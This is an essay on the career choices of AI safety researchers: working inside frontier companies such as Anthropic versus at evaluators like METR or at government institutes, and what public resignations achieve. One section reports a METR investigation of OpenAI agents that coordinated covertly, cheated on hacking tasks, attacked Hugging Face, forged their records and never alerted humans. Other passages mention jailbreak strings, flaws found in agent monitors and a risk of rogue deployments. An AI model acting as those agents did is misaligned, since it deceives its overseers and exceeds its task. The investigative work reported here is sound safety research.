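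Confidentiality also affects which stories outsiders hear. Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, says in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) that he mostly recounts emotional moments, partly because sharing them doesn't violate the spirit of the agreements he signed. One is a lunchtime conversation with a founder, who assured him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov had been leaning towards a contract at OpenAI, but says in retrospect that this was when he decided to join Anthropic. His memoir is useful for understanding how a company wins people over, but it contains little about Anthropic's safety decisions.

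Companies can enforce secrecy about their politics as well as their technology. A former employee told the Washington Post that Anthropic had investigated a leak of Amodei's views on taking money from the Middle East, then fired the person it identified as the source. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Znews' Vietnamese retelling of the story, *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*. If the account is right, the leak was about the ethics of taking money from certain investors, which the public has more reason to know about than a model's design.

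Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier AI companies from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. The largest companies must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and tell them each month what the company has done about their report.

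SB 53 doesn't give this protection to an engineer outside those safety jobs, although California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, or who complains that her managers care too much about beating OpenAI. In Europe, the AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. None of these laws compensates staff if their report causes the share price to fall.

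Carlsmith can write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his own work there, an arrangement that shows what someone with a strong reputation can negotiate. He keeps the communications staff informally updated on what he is planning. He admits that informal and social pressure can still restrict him, and that readers will scrutinise his views differently now that he works for an AI company, which may discourage him from writing about some subjects.

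He also said he wouldn't feel obliged to speak out each time Anthropic did something he disagreed with. This is reasonable for someone with another job to do, but it means that his silence about a decision doesn't necessarily mean he approves of it, even though he is probably freer to criticise it than most of his colleagues.

### Why insiders think better of their employers

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Anthropic's staff tend to think the world is safer with their company in the AI race. Pay may explain some of this difference in opinion, but so could selection, social pressure or better information.

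People who already agree with a company are more likely to apply, get hired and stay. Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to an Axios report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The question is meant to find people who care about more than money, but anyone who wants the job can guess which answer Anthropic wants. According to Znews, a candidate also had to read Amodei's essays before the interview, and even applicants for administrative jobs had to pass an interview on the company's culture.

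Departures can raise the share of staff who trust a company's leaders even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people join a company, and half trust its leaders while the rest have doubts. Each year, 10 per cent of those who trust the leaders leave, as do 40 per cent of those with doubts. After two years, about 41 of the first group and 18 of the second remain, so the share who trust the leaders has risen from 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

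Social pressure leads people to adopt their colleagues' views for reasons they wouldn't endorse. 80,000 Hours spoke to people who warned against joining AI companies because of this. It thought staff were unlikely to reverse their views completely, since the leading companies have some concern about the risks themselves, but expected that staff might come to take the risks less seriously. At Anthropic, Amodei addresses the whole company twice a month in talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post. Znews reported that, according to people who had met them, Anthropic's staff often repeated his positions. But they may have been hired because they already held those positions.

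Insiders may also be right. They see how managers make decisions, how often safety work changes a model, and which outside criticisms rest on a misunderstanding. A researcher who rules out changing her mind in her employer's favour can't learn from the job. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who hold different views on AI, but he refused to promise that his own views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he thought he had no strong reason to distrust conclusions he hadn't yet reached.

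Seymour Lieberman's *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956) gives evidence that a job can change people's views. It surveyed workers at an American factory in the 1950s, before 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards. Compared with similar workers who kept their old jobs, the new foremen became more favourable to management and the new stewards more favourable to the union. Eight of the foremen later returned to the shop floor because of a recession, and their views largely reverted.

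The foremen's position and the people around them seem to have affected their views more than selection or better information. Selection can't explain why their views changed after they were promoted. Better information is also a poor explanation, because the eight who were demoted presumably remembered what they had learned as foremen. But eight people is a tiny sample, and a foreman's loyalty to management is different from a scientist's belief about AI. Someone could run a similar study at AI companies by asking recruits the same questions before they join, each year they stay and after they leave.

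| What researchers could compare | If selection explains the gap | If social pressure does | If better information does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits and similar people who declined an offer, before the job starts | Recruits already think better of the company | No difference | No difference |
| Recruits before they join and two years later | Little change | More favourable | More favourable |
| The same people a year after leaving | Little change | Less favourable again | Still more favourable |
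| Outsiders before and after the company gives them similar access | Little change | Little change | More favourable |

The study should ask staff about their company separately from AI in general, because someone can remain just as afraid of AI while coming to trust her employer more. To find out how pay affects judgement, researchers could compare people who joined at the same time but have different amounts of unvested equity. They would also have to keep the answers from employers, or staff might say what their managers want to hear.

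The six METR researchers working inside Anthropic could provide an early version of the last comparison if they recorded their opinions of the company before arriving and do so again after leaving. Access hasn't led METR to report only good news. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely because of AI's help.

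### Staff who speak out or leave

Some employees have remained very pessimistic and said so publicly. When Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both statements appear in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The article also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 5 per cent. Years inside the company therefore haven't made Hubinger less worried than the typical researcher surveyed.

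Hubinger and Marks spoke up about seven weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, when the company had good reason to want calm investors. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Hubinger and Marks wouldn't have written what they did if they had been willing to say anything to protect their shares.

However, warnings that AI is dangerous fit Anthropic's own argument that careful people should build it first. If working there has changed its staff's views, the change may show more in what they think should be done about AI than in how dangerous they think it is. A stronger sign of independence would be an employee publicly arguing that Anthropic should give up its lead, or that a rival deserves more trust than Amodei gives it.

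Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This seems to count against the idea that pay and colleagues make people less concerned, since senior staff have usually been paid more and spent longer with their colleagues. But Nolan reported in her article on Anthropic's culture that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. They may have started out much more worried than later recruits, and still be more worried now even if each of them has become less so.

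Some people leave despite the money. Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his equity had vested, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. Cases like these don't show how many others stay because of their shares.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter of February 2026 is the most direct testimony from a senior safety researcher about pressure on people's values. He wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society more broadly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took the letter as a sign that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and linked it to the company's work with the Pentagon and its acceptance of money from authoritarian regimes. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits,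 warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) applied the remark about pressure to the safety team in particular.

The passage doesn't support either reading very well. Sharma doesn't say who applied the pressure, which decision it affected or whether anyone gave in, and his sentence covers all of society, so it could describe almost any workplace. He was in a good position to notice if safety staff were compromising, so his words deserve some weight. They would deserve much more if he had named one safeguard his team asked for and didn't get, though the confidentiality rules on former staff may have stopped him.

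## What the same people achieve outside the companies

A safety researcher who turns down a frontier AI company can do similar work for an independent evaluator, a government institute, a university or a policy group. Someone already committed to AI safety who takes the company job usually gives up what she would have achieved at one of these places.

### Pay, staff and access

METR comes closest to matching the companies on salary. It advertised one technical post, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, at $286,000 to $503,000 a year, and on its *Careers* page it describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. As a non-profit, it has no shares to offer. The engineer in the earlier example would therefore lose roughly $300,000 a year by choosing METR, which is what her yearly shares were worth before the price rose.

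In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, explains why METR pays so much. METR checks companies' arguments that their models are safe, and these arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies train the models. METR therefore needs people who could otherwise work at the companies.

METR has more trouble finding researchers than paying them. According to its *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If a researcher costs $700,000 a year, including computing and overheads, that would pay for about 100 researchers for a year. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR in 2026 as a 30-person organisation. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. An experienced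 researcher who joins METR may therefore fill a post that would otherwise stay empty, and so make more difference than if she had displaced another candidate.

Other employers pay much less.

| Employer | Pay for technical staff | Access to unreleased models | Who can restrict its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $286,000 to $503,000 in one advert | By agreement with each company | Companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 adverts | By agreement with each company | Companies and ministers |
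| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Federal pay, usually below $200,000 | By agreement with each company | Companies and the administration |
| University | Often below $50,000 for a doctoral student | Rarely any | Funders, and companies that close accounts |

The British institute is the largest of the specialist testers, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million in 2025. CAISI, the American institute, has had far less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, about a seventh of what METR raised in six months. Neither institute needs money from the companies, but both answer to politicians. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from CAISI's name and shifted its mission toward innovation and national security.

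METR takes no money from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free computing credit. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so it can't receive the money that Anthropic's staff plan to give away. The rule doesn't mention investors, and METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* points out that METR also employs several former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR is therefore more independent of the companies' money than of the social circle the companies came from.

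Companies also have to trust an outsider to keep their secrets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models (METR, 2026). Attackers later probed its public systems for weaknesses, but METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Companies could still reasonably ask whether 30 people can protect an unreleased model as well as their own security departments can.

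### What outsiders have produced

Researchers can do some useful work without an AI company's permission. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and CAIS used freely available models to find strings of text that made ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots answer harmful requests. One of the researchers, Zico Kolter, now chairs OpenAI's safety committee, so a university post can also lead to influence over a company. CAISI could test models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's help because anyone can download them. It reported in 2025 that agents built on one of these models were about 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

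Other experiments depend on a company's help. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, worked with OpenAI to train the company's o3 model to consider rules against deception before acting. Apollo couldn't have retrained o3 by itself. In the two organisations' tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The model also became better at recognising tests, which may explain part of the improvement.

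An outsider can also compare rival companies, which no employee can do. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge (METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). Each company could decide which of its private evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

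METR has also found weaknesses that company staff had missed. In March 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Anthropic has at least four times as many safety staff as METR has employees, yet one METR researcher found flaws they had missed, which suggests that outsiders add something that more internal hiring might not.

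### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's best-known work of 2026 is its investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. An agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a "flag". Some tasks were impossible because the software didn't have the kind of weakness they required.

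OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how the agents discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat. Within hours they had found a way to generate the flag for any task, but they assumed the scoring program would read their records and reject a flag they hadn't obtained legitimately. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never enabled such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

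The agents also learned to falsify their own records, and the investigators found small-scale forgeries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but a search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks such investigations require, and METR got only part of that access.

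| What METR thinks investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of training data for similar behaviour | None, because OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training |

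More time and data made a large difference. OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected. It later invited them back twice, for six days in all, and shared 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects. It was part of the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others, so a report written after the first visit would have been wrong about who was in charge.

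Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, because they were often millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model, and the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. One copy of the model summarised this without making clear that it was deceptive. A second copy suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the plan.

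OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let the investigators publish only 30 of them word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

They also admitted worrying that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An evaluator whose next investigation depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism, much as an employee might to keep her job or her shares.

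LessWrong readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued about whether the investigation deserved to be called independent. One said no other industry would call it that, and wanted investigators of AI incidents to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Another thought the report had serious limits but was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

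The second reader is right about the questions the report covers. The report contains embarrassing details that OpenAI might not have volunteered, and it describes its own weaknesses at length. But it doesn't assess whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack or whether its repairs are adequate, because OpenAI ruled out both subjects. A legal right of access for investigators would remove much of this problem. Without one, evaluators rely partly on sympathetic people inside the companies, such as the researchers who answered questions and assembled the extra data.

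### Policy staff

In May 2026, a company could show METR its internal models without any change in the law. Policy staff do much of their work in legislatures and ministries, where having worked for a company can be both an advantage and a liability.

An official who has run safety tests at an AI company knows which records to ask for, how long a test takes, and when a claim of technical difficulty is an excuse. Christiano left OpenAI, worked at a non-profit, and became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Jade Leung left OpenAI's governance team for the British institute, became its chief technology officer, and now also advises the prime minister on AI.

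The same history can bias an official towards a former employer or make others suspect bias. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. A recruit with Anthropic shares would have to sell them or stay out of decisions about Anthropic, which may be the decisions the agency hired her to make. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so until then staying out of those decisions may be their only option.

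Funding can create a conflict of interest even for someone who has never worked at a company. In 2023 Politico questioned the influence of Horizon fellows in Congress, because Open Philanthropy paid for them and had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The fellows could still give useful advice, but a senator who learns of the connection only later may trust them less. A fellow should tell the office who pays for her position and which companies the donors have invested in.

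Officials also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. They can explain to the company what governments need. They can also help it argue against rules it dislikes, because they know how agencies make decisions and who makes them. Senior American officials generally can't lobby their old agency for a year after they leave, but they can advise colleagues who do.

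When a specialist leaves a public agency for a frontier AI company, the agency may lose more than the company gains. If the agency takes nine months to recruit and vet a replacement, who then works at half speed for a year, it loses 15 months of an experienced official's work. The company, offering several times the salary, could probably have hired someone else within weeks. The agency may also lose someone foreign officials trust. If she was the only one who understood a technical agreement with a company, her successor has to rely on that company's explanation of it.

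The loss is smaller when outside groups can supply the expertise. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, and METR helps the European AI Office work out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. But only an official can turn such advice into a decision. So when a policy analyst has offers from a company and a government, the work she would do in government is usually harder to replace, provided the agency has some authority and will let her use it.

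### Resigning in public

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently in a capabilities role on pretraining. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

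He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Neither he nor Anthropic has said how much the equity was worth. If his grant was $1.2 million, as in the earlier example, two more months would have earned him $150,000, and he also gave up everything he would have earned after that. He still owns equity in OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, but he criticised both companies, so it is hard to see how he expected to profit.

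Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that it would have to cut corners later, and thought exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify going faster. His resignation is therefore evidence of what people inside the companies believe and the pressures they feel, but not of misconduct.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's post got about 19 times as many views as Leike's, even though Leike had led a large safety team and made a more specific complaint, that the team was denied resources.

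Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. By September most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, so a warning about AI companies reached people who already disliked those companies. He adds that claims can spread, true or not, because people see others repeating them. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks the Hugging Face attack had also made the public more attentive. He notes that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups to spread the news. Lambert considers this normal and believes Coxon was sincere, although he thinks the chance of human extinction from AI is too low to be worth discussing.

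Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Four days after the post, Amodei published his first essay calling for slower development. He may have been planning it for some time, so the dates alone don't show that Coxon influenced him. The clearest effect of the resignation was to alert people who had never thought about the danger, and nobody yet knows how long their interest will last.

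### Moving to an evaluator

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, about two weeks before Coxon resigned, to join METR, which assesses Anthropic and other companies. He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's post led him to do it at once. His new job gives him a professional interest in persuading people that outside assessment matters.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, also describes safety researchers caught in a race. He thinks even holding AI progress at its present pace would help, and that engineers could build the technical tools for this. He doubts governments will act while only the companies can see what their most advanced systems do, and he argues that a company could lose control of its AI without the public finding out.

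Benton wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and to report accidents and near misses. He also wants minimum standards for their safety policies and outside checks on whether they comply, some of which he can do himself at METR.

One rule of thumb is that each doubling of a workforce brings the same benefit. By that rule, a researcher adds about four times as much to a group of 30 as to Anthropic's 119 safety staff, assuming that doubling either group would be equally valuable. Doubling Anthropic's staff might be worth more, because Anthropic can change its own models, while METR has to persuade the company to do so. It would have to be worth more than about four times as much for Benton's move to have done harm on this measure.

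Anthropic lost no safety work when Coxon left, because he had been training models. His leaving may have slowed the company slightly, though by less than the two hours estimated earlier if it soon replaced him. But he left the industry altogether, and a resignation gets most of its attention in the first few weeks. Benton's post reached far fewer people, and his influence will depend on years of work that the public may never notice. Someone deciding whether to leave a safety role should probably follow Benton's example unless she has something important to tell the public, because she can control how good her next job is but not whether a post spreads.

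### Earlier leavers and the right to warn

Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI until 2024, when he left because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. He kept his freedom to criticise it and then founded the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes how competition could lead to disaster within a few years. Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it. Kokotajlo's new job used the same skills and didn't depend on a single announcement.

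In June 2024 he and 12 others signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The letter asked companies to end agreements that prevent criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and support a culture of open criticism. It also asked them not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

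All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company who gave his name. The letter was partly about the risk of retaliation, so their anonymity was some evidence for its argument.

California's SB 53 now gives some safety staff rights similar to those in the letter's second request. Other campaigners and legislators worked for such protections, so the 13 signatories can't claim the law as their achievement. But they asked for rules that would help everyone who came after them, and such rules may do more good than one person's warning.

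### Why leavers need to have been insiders

People listened to Coxon because he had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Campaigners who had never worked there had made similar arguments for years to much smaller audiences. One drawback of the boycott Ellen proposed is that if everyone worried about AI refused to join the companies, there would eventually be no former insiders to confirm what happens in them.

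Coxon's example doesn't justify joining a company in order to resign. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier warnings since 2023 from prominent people who left or from groups of staff, and none reached an audience like Coxon's. An engineer who trains models for three years in the hope of a famous resignation would certainly speed up AI a little, and would probably leave with little public attention. If people discovered her plan, they would also have less reason to believe her. A safety researcher can avoid this tradeoff, because her work can be worth doing even if she never speaks out.

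People who leave also depend on people who stay. Coxon was young and had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he would have been easy to dismiss. That became much harder when Hubinger, a senior researcher still at the company, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger's comment might have attracted less attention without the resignation. Together they probably had more influence than either would have had alone, which is a reason to want critics both inside and outside the companies.

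Public resignations reveal little about how most people who leave feel. Suppose 40 people leave a company's safety teams in one year, ten because they distrust its leaders and 30 for family reasons or better jobs. If two of the ten say why publicly, outsiders hear the same two warnings as they would if 30 had left in distrust and only those two had spoken.

Interviews could separate these cases. Anthropic could let the METR researchers working in its offices speak confidentially to everyone who leaves a safety role, then publish how many left over a disagreement about risk. This wouldn't reveal anyone's name or any detail of a model. When few people leave, METR would need to combine several months of answers so that managers couldn't guess who had said what. If the company refused to let METR publish even a total, candidates would have some reason for concern.

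### Whether Anthropic employs too much of the field's talent

Anthropic employs a small share of the people in AI safety. Glass.ai counted 119 there, which is 3 to 6 per cent of Kidd's estimate for the whole field. Anthropic says the count is too low, but even 300 would be 7.5 to 15 per cent. The complaint is more convincing for senior researchers, who are scarce everywhere. Leike, Hubinger, Karnofsky and Carlsmith all work at Anthropic, and each could have led a team somewhere else.

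Carlsmith accepts that this concentration is a problem. People who work together may start to think alike and become reluctant to criticise their employer. Other organisations might make better use of some of them. The field is also more exposed if something goes wrong at one company. In June 2026, for example, the White House forced two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, as The Next Web reported. An order like that could disrupt the work of many of the field's most experienced people.

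Concentrating people in one company also has advantages. Carlsmith expected to benefit from having many colleagues with similar concerns, and a large team can take on projects that six people in separate organisations couldn't. Outside groups also provide less variety than you might expect from how many there are. METR shares a building in Berkeley with several AI safety groups, and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project is one floor above it, so moving ten people from Anthropic to that building would increase the variety of their employers more than the variety of their ideas.

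Carlsmith's thought experiment imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, and its result can change a great deal depending on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Suppose 119 safety researchers each do 10 units of good at Anthropic, or 1,190 in total. Suppose also that without the company, 60 would work for other AI companies, 30 for evaluators or governments, and 29 outside AI safety.

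| Where they would work | People | Good done by each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI companies | 60 | 8 | 480 |
| Evaluators and governments | 30 | 9 | 270 |
| Outside AI safety | 29 | 1 | 29 |
| All | 119 | | 779 |

On these invented figures, Anthropic's existence adds 411 units of safety work, about a third of what its researchers appear to produce. If the 30 people in the second row would each do 20 units, because those organisations are so short of experienced people, the total without Anthropic rises to 1,109 and the company adds only 81. Much less harm from the rest of its business would then outweigh the benefit.

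The same reasoning reduces the harm Anthropic is responsible for. Many of its engineers would probably be training models at OpenAI or Google if it didn't exist. Some work outside the companies might also not have happened without Anthropic. METR's first safety evaluations, in 2022, grew out of informal work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR might have found it harder to get started with one fewer company willing to cooperate. A fair comparison has to consider what the engineers and evaluators, as well as the safety researchers, would have done without Anthropic.

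A candidate only needs to compare her own offers. Carlsmith thought his work on Claude's instructions suited Anthropic notably better than anywhere else, and accepted that he was adding to the concentration of safety talent there. Few safety roles are tied so closely to one employer. For example, someone who tests whether agents can evade monitoring could do much the same work at METR, for a similar salary, on several companies' systems.
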